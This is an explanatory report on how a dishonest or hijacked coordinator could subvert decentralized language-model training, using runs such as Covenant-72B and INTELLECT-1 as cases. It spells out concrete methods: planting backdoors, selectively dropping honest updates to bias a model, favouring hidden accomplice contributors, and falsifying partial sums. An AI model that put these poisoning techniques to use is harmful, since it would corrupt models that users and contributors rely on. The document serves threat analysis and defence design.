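# What a malicious or compromised coordinator can do in a decentralized training run

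## What a coordinator does in a decentralized training run

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers in the models below. The weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them. A computer feeds the model a batch of text, measures how far its predictions missed (the loss), works out which small change to each weight would have lowered the loss (the gradient), and makes that change. Repeating this step over hundreds of billions of words produces a model that can write. Anyone with the file of finished weights can run the model, and changing the file can change what the model does.

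In a decentralized training run, separate parties train one model together over the internet, each on its own machines, whereas most companies train inside data centres that they control. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes these community runs from those in which a large cloud company links several data centres but still controls every machine. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest community runs at about a thousandth of the computation used for the biggest models of that year, though growing roughly twentyfold a year.

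Contributors (also called peers, miners, workers or nodes) supply the computation. Somebody has to decide whose work counts, which data each contributor trains on, which program they all run and which weights are the official ones. Whoever controls any of these decisions is a coordinator. It may be a single server, a company, or a validator, which scores contributors' work and so influences whose work the run uses.

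The coordinator is the party best placed to make a decentralized training run differ from its public design. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, notes that customers of commercial laboratories cannot know whether someone poisoned a model during training. Long argues that decentralized training removes this risk entirely because the design, the data mix and the algorithms are public and "any alterations are known". That follows only if the actual run matches the public design. Long also acknowledges that the usual defences against malicious contributors leave the parameter server, the machine that combines everyone's work, as a single point of failure.

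### Why contributors share their work only occasionally

Home internet connections are far too slow for the obvious way to divide the work, which is to give each contributor a copy of the model and different text, and to average everyone's gradients after every step. Epoch AI calculated that one exchange of gradients would take about eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Training needs some 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

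Contributors therefore train alone for a while and exchange only the result. In INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's run of a 10-billion-weight model, they worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then took between one and seven minutes to synchronise (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024). This reduces traffic, but it also affects oversight, because the shared weights change only rarely and each change includes the results of a lot of work that only the contributor who did it observed.

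### One round of DiLoCo

The common method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. One round goes as follows. Every contributor starts from the same weights, θ. Each takes H training steps alone on its own shard (its assigned piece of the data) and arrives at slightly different weights, θᵢ for contributor i. Each then computes the difference

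Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

and sends it. This difference is the contributor's update; papers also call it a pseudo-gradient, because it plays the part that a gradient plays in an ordinary step. Aggregation follows: the run averages the updates of all k contributors and applies the average to the old weights with a step size α,

new θ = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k

and the next round begins from the new θ. If α is 1, the formula reduces to the plain average of everyone's finished weights.

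Suppose one weight starts at 2.0 and three contributors end at 1.7, 1.8 and 2.2. Their updates are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2, which average 0.1, so with α = 1 the new weight is 1.9. If the coordinator leaves out the third contributor, the average becomes 0.25 and the new weight 1.75. The third contributor can't detect this from the starting value, its own 2.2 and the returned 1.75, because many honest pairs of updates from the other two would give the same result. If the coordinator wants the weight to be 1.5, it could simply announce that value. It could also add a fourth update of its own, but that update would have to be 1.7, nearly six times as large as any honest one, and would look odd to anyone who could see the updates.

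The original paper used a more elaborate rule than this formula. Its outer step has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of earlier averages, so anyone redoing a merge needs that stored history as well as the round's updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), the report on a 72-billion-weight model that contributors trained over the internet with H = 30, uses the simple formula. The organisers kept α at 1 for most of the run and lowered it to 0.65 when progress stalled late in training, so a mid-run change to the merging rule is not by itself a sign of abuse.

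DiLoCo works surprisingly well. Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-weight model with eight contributors and H = 500. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for a run of the same length and computation that synchronised at every step. Each contributor took 64,000 steps, but the run needed only 128 merges. This reduces the bandwidth an honest run needs, but anyone checking the run would have to verify 128 large merges.

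With the simplest outer rule, DiLoCo is the same algorithm as Federated Averaging, the standard method of federated learning, in which phones or hospitals train a shared model on private data that never leaves them. In federated learning, contributors are called clients and the coordinator is called the server. Because the merge is the same, the attack mechanisms studied in federated learning also apply to decentralized runs. The measured results are much less safe to apply, since most come from small image classifiers.

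### The roles and the powers that come with them

A coordinator may hold one of the following roles or all six, and different parties may hold different ones.

| Role | What its holder decides | What a dishonest holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Who may join the run, and when | Shut out honest contributors; admit machines that it secretly controls |
| Scoring | Whose updates enter the average | Drop contributions; favour its own |
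| Data | Which shard each contributor trains on, and in what order | Swap the data or rearrange it |
| Code | Which program every contributor runs | Push changed code to everybody at once |
| Summing | How the accepted updates become new weights | Alter the weighting, insert an update of its own, return weights that are not the average, or send different weights to different contributors |
| Official checkpoint | Which saved copy of the weights counts as the model | Publish an altered copy, or go on training after the contributors have left |

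A malicious or compromised coordinator could abuse these roles to sabotage the run, steal rewards or slant the model's opinions. The hardest aim to spot is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. A backdoored model does well on ordinary tests, and every role in the table offers some way to insert a backdoor.

Systems called decentralized assign these roles in quite different ways. The company Pluralis Research used its system Agora to train an 8.6-billion-weight model over 40 days on 330 contributor nodes. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as having "no central orchestrator on the training path". However, a single component, the Authorizer, admits every newcomer, checks its software package, assigns it to a part of the model and limits how fast others can join. Pluralis also hosts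 the services that save checkpoints and monitor the run. The software check is meant to keep malicious contributors out, but it also lets whoever runs the Authorizer decide which software is correct.

Google's recent design, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), instead replaces the joint exchange with a central program, the syncer, which does the summing. The syncer waits until a minimum number of contributors have reported and leaves out the rest. It gives each remaining contributor's update a weight based on the amount of text processed and the number of steps taken, then sends back the result, which overwrites the contributor's own weights. The design is meant to keep training going when machines fail. In a simulated fleet of 2.4 million chips, sixteen separate groups spent 86% of the cluster's time on useful work, against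 40% for the best single synchronised group. But a dishonest coordinator could use the same operations to drop contributions (the "scoring" row of the table) by leaving out updates, or to alter results (the "summing" row) by re-weighting and overwriting. A contributor whose update was left out could reasonably assume it had arrived too late.

Small federated systems, at least, can run without a coordinator. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) describes one in which every machine starts each round at a set time, because a compromised coordinator "could suppress or fabricate round signals". The only central process receives measurements and cannot send anything. Someone still announces the starting time and, presumably, writes the software.

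*DABS* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows most clearly what an attacker can do with the summing role alone. Its authors believed it was the first study of a malicious server that plants a backdoor in federated learning. They simulated 100 contributors training an image classifier. Every ten rounds, the server overwrote a very thin slice of the network with one it had prepared to respond to a small white patch in the picture. The classifier then gave patched pictures the attacker's label every time. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by 0.42 percentage points when all contributors had similar data and by 0.17 when their data differed. A single malicious contributor that poisoned its own training data also reached 100% in the first setting, but accuracy on normal pictures fell by 1.75 points. In the second setting, its backdoor ended at 0.02% because the honest updates had erased it. The server's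 slice is not averaged with honest updates, because the server writes it directly into the network. The experiment is small and does not establish that such a slice would survive in a language model with billions of weights. The attack would also make every tenth set of weights differ from the average of the updates that supposedly produced it, but contributors in ordinary federated learning cannot compute that average.

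### Malicious or compromised

A malicious coordinator abuses its position on purpose. A compromised coordinator is run by an honest organisation, but someone else has gained control of its powers, such as an employee acting alone, a thief with a stolen signing key or password, or an intruder on the server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, treats the two as one attacker with full control of the server "either by design or by compromising the device".

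Contributors are right to treat a malicious coordinator and a compromised one as the same threat, because the weights, software releases, data assignments and lists of accepted updates they receive look the same whoever prepared them. A signature does not help, because it proves only that the sender had the key. A good reputation doesn't help much either, because it is evidence of the organisation's intentions but weak evidence that its passwords are secure.

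The distinction between a malicious and a compromised coordinator does matter for recovery and for how much power the attacker has. A compromised coordinator still has honest staff with access to internal logs, who can replace keys and restore an earlier checkpoint once they discover the attack. A malicious coordinator may control the logs too. An intruder may also gain only some of the coordinator's powers. For example, a stolen password for the software repository gives only the code role, whereas a company that turns dishonest keeps all its roles.

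### Four possible observers

Who could notice an abuse depends mostly on what they have in front of them. Four positions cover the cases.

An ordinary contributor has the weights it receives in each round, its own shard and update, and the program on its machine. In the threat model of *No More Guessing* (2026), a study of privacy attacks, contributors trust the server and apply the weights it sends without verifying them.

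A record-keeping contributor has the same access but stores the updates, data and checkpoints it handles and compares them with what others received. The value of this archive depends heavily on the design of the run. In Covenant-72B, a validator chooses the updates, but all contributors download the chosen ones and do the averaging themselves, so anyone with an archive could repeat the calculation. Under a central server, a contributor has only its own updates and the weights it got back, but comparing records can still reveal that the server sent different weights to different contributors. *Sniper Backdoor* (2022) studies a server that sends a backdoored image classifier to one victim and a clean one to everybody else. The victim and another contributor would find the difference if they compared fingerprints of their weights, but neither could find it alone. Agora splits the model into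 seven stages and gives each worker only one, so no contributor ever has the full weights. This protects the model from theft but also limits each contributor's archive to its own stage.

An outside auditor took no part in the run and works from what the organisers published. For INTELLECT-1, they published the final model, intermediate checkpoints, the training data and the training framework. The auditor still has to trust that contributors used the published data, unless someone published a commitment to it beforehand, which is a fingerprint (hash) that would expose a later change.

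The last party is the user, who has only the finished model, either as a file of weights or through a service that returns only its answers. A user can test how the model behaves but does not know which trigger to try.

### Where defence research places the attacker

Nearly all of the extensive research on backdoors in jointly trained models assumes the attacker is a contributor. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) notes that papers usually assume a trustworthy server, though a server may be curious or be hijacked during training.

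The newest work still assumes that the coordinating server follows the protocol. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) assumes an honest majority of contributors and an "honest-but-curious and uncompromised" server, which may inspect the updates but always follows the protocol. In *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a malicious contributor who cannot interfere with the server's aggregation. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026), the attacker controls several contributors and can study the defence in advance, but the server still computes every score. The results against such attackers are strong. Subramanian and colleagues built an attack to evade their own defence, and it succeeded 100% of the time under plain averaging but 1.53% of the time with the defence switched on.

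Studies of language models trained by many parties place the attacker among the participants. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), the attacker is one machine that holds a middle section of the model. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), where there is no coordinator, one participant infects its neighbours, and a filter at each neighbour cuts the attack's success rate there from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. *SENTINEL* (2026), on verification for decentralized training, attributes disruption, poisoning and backdoors to malicious participants.

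There is a reasonable case for trusting the coordinator when a company trains its own model on its customers' phones, because the company wants the model to work and has little reason to sabotage it. The case is weaker when the server is only a hired intermediary. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) describes this arrangement as frequent in federations of organisations, where contributors "lack a mechanism to verify the correctness of the server's computation". The case is weaker still in an open internet run, where the contributors and eventual users are strangers to the coordinator.

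The defences work by giving the server more discretion, which a dishonest server could abuse. The FedSurrogate server takes an update that it has judged malicious, replaces the most suspicious layers with those of another contributor, shrinks the result and averages it in. This is sensible if the server is honest, but a dishonest server could do the same to any contributor's update and report that the filter had flagged it. Subramanian and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see the server's thresholds and stored history. This secrecy helps against cheating contributors, but it would also stop honest ones from checking the server's decisions.

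A few researchers have dropped the assumption that the server aggregates updates honestly. Privacy researchers already study malicious servers, as in *No More Guessing*, but those servers alter the weights to extract contributors' private data, and the research is not concerned with the quality of the finished model. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) address integrity in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, where they note that the standard filters "all assume an honest execution of the aggregation procedure". Their threat model adds a server that may omit, re-weight or replace updates, falsify the similarity scores the filter relies on, or announce a result that does not follow from the inputs. In their scheme, contributors publish commitments to their updates, and the server must prove cryptographically, without revealing any update, that it applied the agreed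 filter and average to the complete set. Producing and checking the proofs takes minutes at the scale they tested.

That covers scoring and summing under a fixed public rule, but does not change the coordinator's role in admission, data or code. The proofs also hide which updates the server excluded, and even how many, to keep attackers from learning how close they came to the threshold. A contributor can therefore confirm that the server followed the rule, but not whether its own update counted.

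## Choosing whose updates count: the Covenant-72B run

Contributors to Covenant-72B can see which updates the run accepted, unlike contributors in the scheme of Lesaignoux and colleagues. But the evidence behind those choices is stored on one validator's computer.

### An open run on a blockchain

Covenant AI, a developer of decentralized training systems, launched the run on 12 September 2025 and published its report in March 2026. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone could contribute without permission, but *Checkpoint-One*, Covenant AI's progress report from early in the run, put the minimum for a competitive contributor at eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips or the equivalent. In each round, contributors trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results.

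The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens in conventional data centres. It trailed LLaMA-2-70B on most of the other tests in the report. In the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) judged it a standard model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. The run is unusual for its scale and openness. Earlier large runs over the internet, such as INTELLECT-1, admitted only contributors the organisers had approved.

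The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for work on AI. Bittensor consists of subnets, separate marketplaces with their own tasks and rules. Covenant AI ran Subnet 3, known as Templar, where the task was to train a language model. Validators on Bittensor have to deposit, or stake, tokens, and the more a validator has staked, the more its scores count.

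When strangers contribute to a training run, somebody has to filter out useless and harmful updates. Lidin and colleagues counted an average of 24.4 contributors submitting updates in each round of Covenant-72B, of whom 16.9 had their updates included in the average. An honest coordinator therefore left out about three updates in ten, which makes dishonest exclusions hard to spot.

### How Gauntlet scores a contributor

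The filtering software is called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues introduced it in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) and used it to train a smaller model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. Covenant-72B used an adapted version.

In Gauntlet, the validator first runs quick checks on whether the update arrived during the short window at the end of the round, whether it has the right format, and whether the contributor's copy of the model still agrees with the validator's. For the last check, each contributor sends two values from every block of weights, and the validator uses them to work out how many update steps apart the two copies are.

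Next comes the loss test, which costs more because the validator has to run the model. It measures the loss on some text, applies the contributor's update on its own, and measures again:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − β × Δ, D)

Here L is the loss, θ the current weights, D a sample of text, Δ the contributor's update and β a step size. If the loss is 2.500 before the update and 2.497 after, the score is 0.003. A negative score means the update made the model worse. The validator uses a smaller step than the run does because a single update is noisier than an average of many. A full step would often raise the loss even when the update is good.

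The loss test alone would reward copying. Every update is public, so a lazy contributor could take somebody else's good update and submit it as its own. Gauntlet therefore assigns each contributor its own shard of data, and the validator runs the loss test twice, on text from that shard and on random text. A contributor that did train on its shard should improve the loss there by slightly more. The validator records +1 if it did and −1 if it did not, and keeps a running average, μ:

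new μ = γ × μ + (1 − γ) × (+1 or −1)

where γ sets how slowly the average forgets. Over many rounds μ stays above zero for an honest contributor and hovers around zero for a copier, whose updates help equally on both kinds of text.

Loss scores also vary widely from round to round, even when a contributor keeps working the same way, and the validators cannot test every contributor. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, they tested five per round. Gauntlet treats each round's test as a match between the five contributors and feeds the finishing order into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. In simulations, a contributor that processed 800,000 tokens per round soon outranked one that processed 400,000, and a contributor working from a copy of the model three rounds out of date fell in the rankings.

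A contributor's final score is μ multiplied by their rating. Gauntlet ranks contributors by this score and gives each of the top G a weight of 1/G in the average and everyone else zero. G was 15 in the smaller run, and the organisers of Covenant-72B capped it at 20. Since the validators tested only five contributors per round in the smaller run, at least ten of the fifteen updates merged each round were untested and were included because of their senders' past record.

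Both runs also scaled the accepted updates before averaging them, which protects the average from oversized updates. The 1.2-billion-weight run scaled them all to the same size, and Covenant-72B scaled them relative to their median size. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an explainer on the subnet, reports that on a Christmas Day during Templar's development, someone disrupted the whole subnet by submitting updates with very large values, and the developers spent 48 hours repairing it. Scaling also limits the coordinator, which can't steer the result with one oversized update of its own and would have to influence it through its choice of contributors.

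### One validator's list

Several validators may score the same contributors, and Bittensor combines their scores to decide who gets paid. The method, called Yuma Consensus, takes a median of the scores weighted by each validator's stake and cuts back outlying scores (Lui and Sun, 2025, *Bittensor Protocol*). Dishonest validators should together need more than half of the stake to inflate anyone's pay.

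That protection covers the payments, but one party supplies the list of updates to merge. Lidin and colleagues write in the Gauntlet paper that, "for the sake of simplicity", the validator with the highest stake provides both the list of the top G contributors and the location of the checkpoint that newcomers start from. They add that future versions could decentralize both. *Checkpoint-One* describes a similar arrangement for the larger run, in which the validator with the largest stake, "or the most trustworthy one", maintains the checkpoints.

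So the highest-staked validator holds the scoring role and much of the official-checkpoint role. It doesn't hold the summing role, because contributors average the updates themselves. A contributor that distrusted an update could leave it out.

Gauntlet penalizes contributors that merge a different set of updates. They end up with different weights, and the quick check compares those weights with the validator's. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so after eight failures in a row, ignoring any gains in between, only a tenth of it remains. The validator includes the current top G in these checks so it can demote them quickly. The check allows small differences, up to three update steps in the smaller run, where each merge moved every weight up or down by one fixed step. Two copies that disagreed about the direction of every weight would be two steps apart after one round and four after the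 next, so the check would fail only after the second round. A contributor that left out one suspicious update would differ on far fewer weights and could go much longer before failing.

The check exists because, in an earlier version of the system, the developers let copies of the model drift apart and then could not tell whether a poor loss score came from bad work or from a mismatch between copies. But the check measures distance from the validator's weights, whether or not the validator is right. If the highest-staked validator published a dishonest list, only the contributors who followed it would keep their income.

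Newcomers are more exposed because they have no earlier weights to compare with the checkpoint they download. Contributors that need to resynchronise also download it. Covenant AI reports that contributors lost synchronisation during the 72-billion-weight run, when the model's size caused the validator to run out of memory. An altered checkpoint handed out at such a point would reach many contributors at once. Any contributor that had kept its last good weights and the accepted updates since then could still work out what the checkpoint should have contained.

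An attacker would not need a majority of the stake to control Gauntlet's list. The largest single stake is enough, and it could be 10% of the total if everybody else holds less. Someone who bought that many tokens, or stole the wallet that holds them, could decide whose updates count unless the operators named a different validator. Lui and Sun analysed all 64 active subnets up to February 2025 and found that in over half of them, fewer than 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held a median of 66%. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they predate both the 72B run and a large change in how Bittensor values its subnets.

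Others can still check a single scorer. Gradients, a Bittensor subnet where contributors compete to fine-tune existing models, also relies on one main validator, run by the company Rayon Labs. Learn Bittensor's *Gradients* describes independent auditors who check its fairness.

### Dropping honest updates

A coordinator can change a model by leaving out honest updates, without forging anything. Suppose four contributors, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, each submit an update made of two numbers. The first measures progress on the shared task. The second measures a change unrelated to that progress, such as a shift towards one political slant (positive) or the opposite one (negative).

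| Contributor | Progress | Sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Chloe | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Dev | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| Average of all four | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of Ana and Chloe | 0.95 | 0.25 |

If the coordinator accepts only Ana's and Chloe's updates, the model makes 95% of the progress, so the loss falls almost as fast, but the model also moves a quarter of a step sideways. After ten such rounds, it would have moved 9.5 steps forward and 2.5 sideways, instead of 10 forward and none sideways. Anyone who recomputed the averages would find them correct.

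How far this works depends on why the four updates differ. If all four contributors train on samples from the same collection of text, Ana's lean is sampling noise, and she may well lean the other way next round. The noise shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of text behind the update. At Covenant-72B's standard settings, each contributor processed about 11.8 million tokens per round. During the main phase of training, all of that text came from one web collection, so the leans should have been small. Lidin and colleagues assume in the Gauntlet paper that contributors' data are alike, which is why they expect honest updates to be of similar size.

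If Dev instead held all the Spanish text, the coordinator could drop Dev every round and get a model that is bad at Spanish, without inspecting any updates.

Similar data reduces the drift but doesn't remove it, because a determined coordinator could measure every update's lean and choose afresh each round. For a rough estimate, let σ be the standard deviation of one update's lean, and suppose the coordinator picks 17 updates out of 24, close to the averages in Covenant-72B. If it always picks the 17 that lean furthest in the direction it wants, the average shifts that way by about half of σ each round. An impartial choice also shifts the average, by about a quarter of σ, but in a random direction. Random shifts mostly cancel, so after 100 rounds they come to about 2.4σ, while the deliberate shifts add up to nearly 50σ.

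This estimate is idealised, and no experiment supports it. In a real run, honest updates would counteract any drift that raised the loss, so much less drift would accumulate on anything that ordinary training text contradicts. The estimate applies better to changes that barely affect the loss. It also assumes that the coordinator ignores Gauntlet's scores entirely, which a contributor who keeps records might notice.

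Choosing among honest updates seems to be a poor way to plant a backdoor. Those updates teach the model nothing about the trigger, and each one blends millions of tokens, so choosing among two dozen of them gives the coordinator very coarse control. Biasing the model, slowing its training or depriving a rival of income are more plausible aims.

The coordinator can also exclude contributors indirectly, by changing the run's rules. Validators ignore updates that arrive outside the time window, and *Checkpoint-One* reports that the organisers shortened the time available for processing when contributors found ways to work faster. They also revised the reward mechanism during the run to reduce synchronisation problems. Both changes had sensible reasons, but a dishonest coordinator could shorten the window until only its favourites had hardware fast enough to meet it, and the change would look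 like the honest ones.

### What the others can see

Each contributor uploads its updates to its own cloud storage and posts the key for reading them on the blockchain. This makes all updates public and time-stamped, including refused ones. An ordinary contributor can immediately see whether it is on the list of those whose updates count, which most federated systems don't allow.

A contributor can't tell whether it was ranked fairly. Its score depends on which text the validator happened to sample, which contributors it happened to test together, and a rating built up over all the previous rounds. Two honest validators with different samples could rank the same contributors differently. A dishonest validator can therefore rank a contributor sixteenth when it should have been fifteenth and blame noise in the rating, an explanation an honest validator could truthfully give.

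A record-keeping contributor can do better by running the loss test itself on the accepted and refused updates. This requires no training, only measuring the model's loss on sample text with each update applied. The result from a single round would mean little, but if one contributor's refused updates regularly lowered the loss more than the accepted ones did over several hundred rounds, that would be fairly strong evidence of favouritism, at least once the record-keeper had ruled out late uploads and failed checks. Storing the updates is a burden, though. At Covenant-72B's compression settings, each one takes up about 2 gigabytes. The run had been through nearly 3,700 rounds when the organisers noticed, late in training, that progress had stalled, so the accepted updates alone would have filled more than 120 terabytes by then.

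Validators could remove most of the doubt by publishing their samples, test groups and ratings after each round, so that anyone could repeat the scoring exactly. The samples would have to stay secret until the updates were in, or contributors would train on the test text. To meet both needs, the validator could publish a commitment to its random choices before the round and open it afterwards.

Anyone can also compare the highest-staked validator's choices with the scores that other validators post on the blockchain. If it kept merging updates from contributors whom all the others rated poorly, the mismatch would be public. But validators earn more when their scores agree with those backed by the majority of stake, so they have a reason to copy the highest-staked validator's scores without testing any contributors, which is known as weight copying. If some validators have copied, agreement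 between them is weak evidence of fairness.

An outside auditor who arrives after the run has less evidence to examine. The organisers released the final model and intermediate checkpoints, but the updates are in storage that the contributors control and can empty at any time. An auditor cannot tell from the final model alone whose updates went into it.

### Contributors who belong to the coordinator

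By dropping updates, a coordinator can only choose among those that honest contributors send. To get anything else into the average, it needs its own contributors, which it is well placed to admit and favour.

Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem for federated learning in *Lotto*. They point out that even if 99% of 100,000 clients are honest, the other 1,000 could be accomplices of the server. A round typically involves a few hundred clients, so the server could fill it with accomplices. They focus on privacy, because enough accomplices can help the server uncover an honest client's data, and they consider a server unlikely to damage its own model. The problem of who picks the participants is the same whether the server wants to uncover data or damage the model.

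Jiang and colleagues find that selecting clients by merit is harder to secure than selecting them at random. Clients cannot independently check one another's speed or data quality, so they cannot tell whether the server has falsified the measurements. The server can also give its accomplices better machines, so that they earn selection without any falsified measurements. Gauntlet selects by merit, so both objections apply to it.

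Jiang and colleagues propose replacing most of the server's judgement with a lottery. The server may exclude only a fixed share of the weakest clients. Each remaining client then combines its secret key with the round number to compute a random number, and joins if the number falls below a threshold. A proof accompanies the number, so others can check that the client didn't make it up. Finally, the participants sign the list they received and compare signatures, which exposes a server that sent out different lists. The researchers found that this made a round less than 10% longer.

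A similar lottery in a run like Covenant-72B would make favouritism harder, but with around 24 candidates for up to 20 places, it would exclude few of them. It would also ensure only that accomplices make up about the same share of the round as of the population, and in an open run the coordinator can raise that share by registering more machines. Gauntlet discourages ordinary contributors from splitting into several identities by squaring scores before paying out, so one contributor with a score of 2 earns twice as much as two with a score of 1 each combined. This doesn't deter a coordinator that wants places in the average more than it wants money.

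Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 distinct contributor identities over the Covenant-72B run. They treat this as a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can pass from one participant to another. But one party can also hold several identities, so the number of independent participants might have been lower. There is no sign that Covenant AI enrolled machines in secret, but a count of identities could not rule it out.

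Scaling the updates and weighting them equally limits what each hidden contributor can do. Suppose that in a round of 17 updates, the honest ones average (1, 0) and the coordinator's own contributors all send (0.6, 0.8), which has the same size but points mostly sideways. With one such contributor, the average becomes (0.98, 0.05). It takes five to move the average to (0.88, 0.24), which is about the same drift as in the example of Ana and Chloe. Progress then falls by 12%, which people watching the loss might notice.

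A hidden contributor trying to plant a backdoor would probably send something subtler, an honest update with a small addition that teaches the model to respond to a trigger. Gauntlet would do little to stop this, because its loss test uses ordinary text, on which a backdoored model behaves normally. The Gauntlet paper lists undetected malicious contributors as one of the system's remaining risks.

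Honest updates offer some protection because they tend to wear a backdoor away, as they did to the single contributor's backdoor in the image experiment of Sun and colleagues. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) models this as a contest between compromised trainers, who inject the backdoor, and honest ones, who absorb it. In its experiments, the model's owner substantially suppressed backdoors by checking only 10% of the training steps, without making the model less useful. However, the owner in that study is honest. A dishonest coordinator would control both factors that decide the contest, because it sets its own contributors' share of the average and chooses which work to check. It could accept its own updates every round and accept fewer of the honest ones that would otherwise erase the backdoor.

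Designers have begun to treat scorers as potential attackers. *DICE* (2026), a blockchain-based system in which a customer pays strangers to adapt an existing model, accounts for validators that falsify results or collude with workers. It still assumes that the customer is honest, on the grounds that a rational customer would not undermine its own goal of getting a good model. That reasoning does not rule out a coordinator that wants a good model with a backdoor.

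### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, a few weeks after publishing its report, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling a system that is presented as having no single controller. Dare and Steeves both co-wrote the 2025 Gauntlet paper.

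Dare accused Steeves of suspending emissions (the newly issued tokens that pay for subnets' work) to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away the team's power to moderate its community channels, deprecating its subnet infrastructure without consultation, and selling tokens in large, visible amounts at moments of conflict. Dare also said that Steeves effectively controlled the "triumvirate", the three people whose joint signatures authorise upgrades to the network. TAO's price fell 15% within two hours of the announcement.

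The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports Steeves's reply the next day. He wrote that he could not suspend emissions. He said he had sold some of his holdings in the three subnets because they were not running and were burning nearly all of their rewards, destroying the tokens instead of paying them out. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, he said, and affected emissions just as anybody's sales would. He acknowledged temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves called honest criticism, but denied removing Dare's moderator role. He said he didn't know what the accusation about infrastructure meant.

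The two accounts of the emissions conflict less than they appear to. Trading in a subnet's tokens affects its emissions, so a large holder can reduce a team's income by selling, without any special access to the network. It is unclear whether sales of that size could have mattered much. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* supports Steeves's account of the burning. It reports that Templar burned half of its contributor rewards during the 72B run and at least 95% afterwards. It describes the higher rate as a deliberate policy for the period between large training runs, when a contest for the best optimisation work continued.

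Steeves did not answer the accusation about the triumvirate. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, a website called Tao Papers appeared on the day of the announcement and claimed that 38 of the network's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure Steeves controlled. The other two signers allegedly added their signatures within minutes. The website relied on unnamed whistleblowers and blockchain records. The timing of its launch is a reason for caution, but other people can at least check the signatures.

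The accusations concerned payments and governance. Nobody in these reports alleged that anyone had tampered with Covenant-72B, whose training had already finished. The dispute is still relevant to who could interfere with such a run, because Covenant AI coordinated it on a platform it did not control, and Gauntlet relies on payments to keep contributors honest. Someone who can cut a subnet's income can put pressure on the coordinator and drive contributors away, and someone who controls network upgrades could change how validators' scores determine pay.

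## Changing the average or the weights: Prime Intellect's two runs

Covenant-72B's leading validator can choose which updates count, but it can't change their sum, because every contributor computes it. The company Prime Intellect arranged its two decentralized runs differently. In INTELLECT-1 (2024), the contributors' machines passed partial sums around a ring. In INTELLECT-2 (2025), outsiders only generated answers to practice problems, and a cluster the company trusted computed every change to the weights. There is no sign of tampering in either run, but a dishonest coordinator would have had very different opportunities to tamper in each, and anyone watching would have had very different opportunities to detect it.

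### INTELLECT-1: partial sums round a ring

Thirty providers contributed machines to INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in autumn 2024, with up to fourteen nodes of eight chips each working at once. After every hundred training steps, the nodes averaged their updates with a ring all-reduce, a standard method in which each node passes a running total to the next.

Suppose three nodes hold the updates 2, 4 and 6 for one weight, so the correct average is 4. The first node passes on 2. The second adds its 4 and passes on 6. The third adds its 6 and sends the total, 12, around the ring in a second pass so that every node has it. Each node divides by three and gets 4.

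Now suppose the second node adds an extra 3 to the running total. It passes on 9 instead of 6, the third node arrives at 15, and all three nodes end up with an average of 5 instead of 4. The third node can't detect the change from the 9 alone, because honest updates of 2 and 7 would have produced the same total. Comparing the finished weights doesn't reveal it either, because all three nodes have the same wrong weights.

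The first and third nodes could learn more by comparing the numbers they sent and received. The first sent 2 and the third received 9, so the second must have added 7. But they still couldn't tell that 7 was false, because only the second node knows what its training produced. Somebody would have to redo its training steps to find out.

Tampering with the running total therefore has the same effect as submitting a false update. The ring is weaker than Covenant-72B's method because nobody sees the individual updates, so nobody can limit their size. The last node in line has the most control because it can produce any average. For example, if the other two nodes' updates add up to 6, it can make the average 10 by announcing a total of 30.

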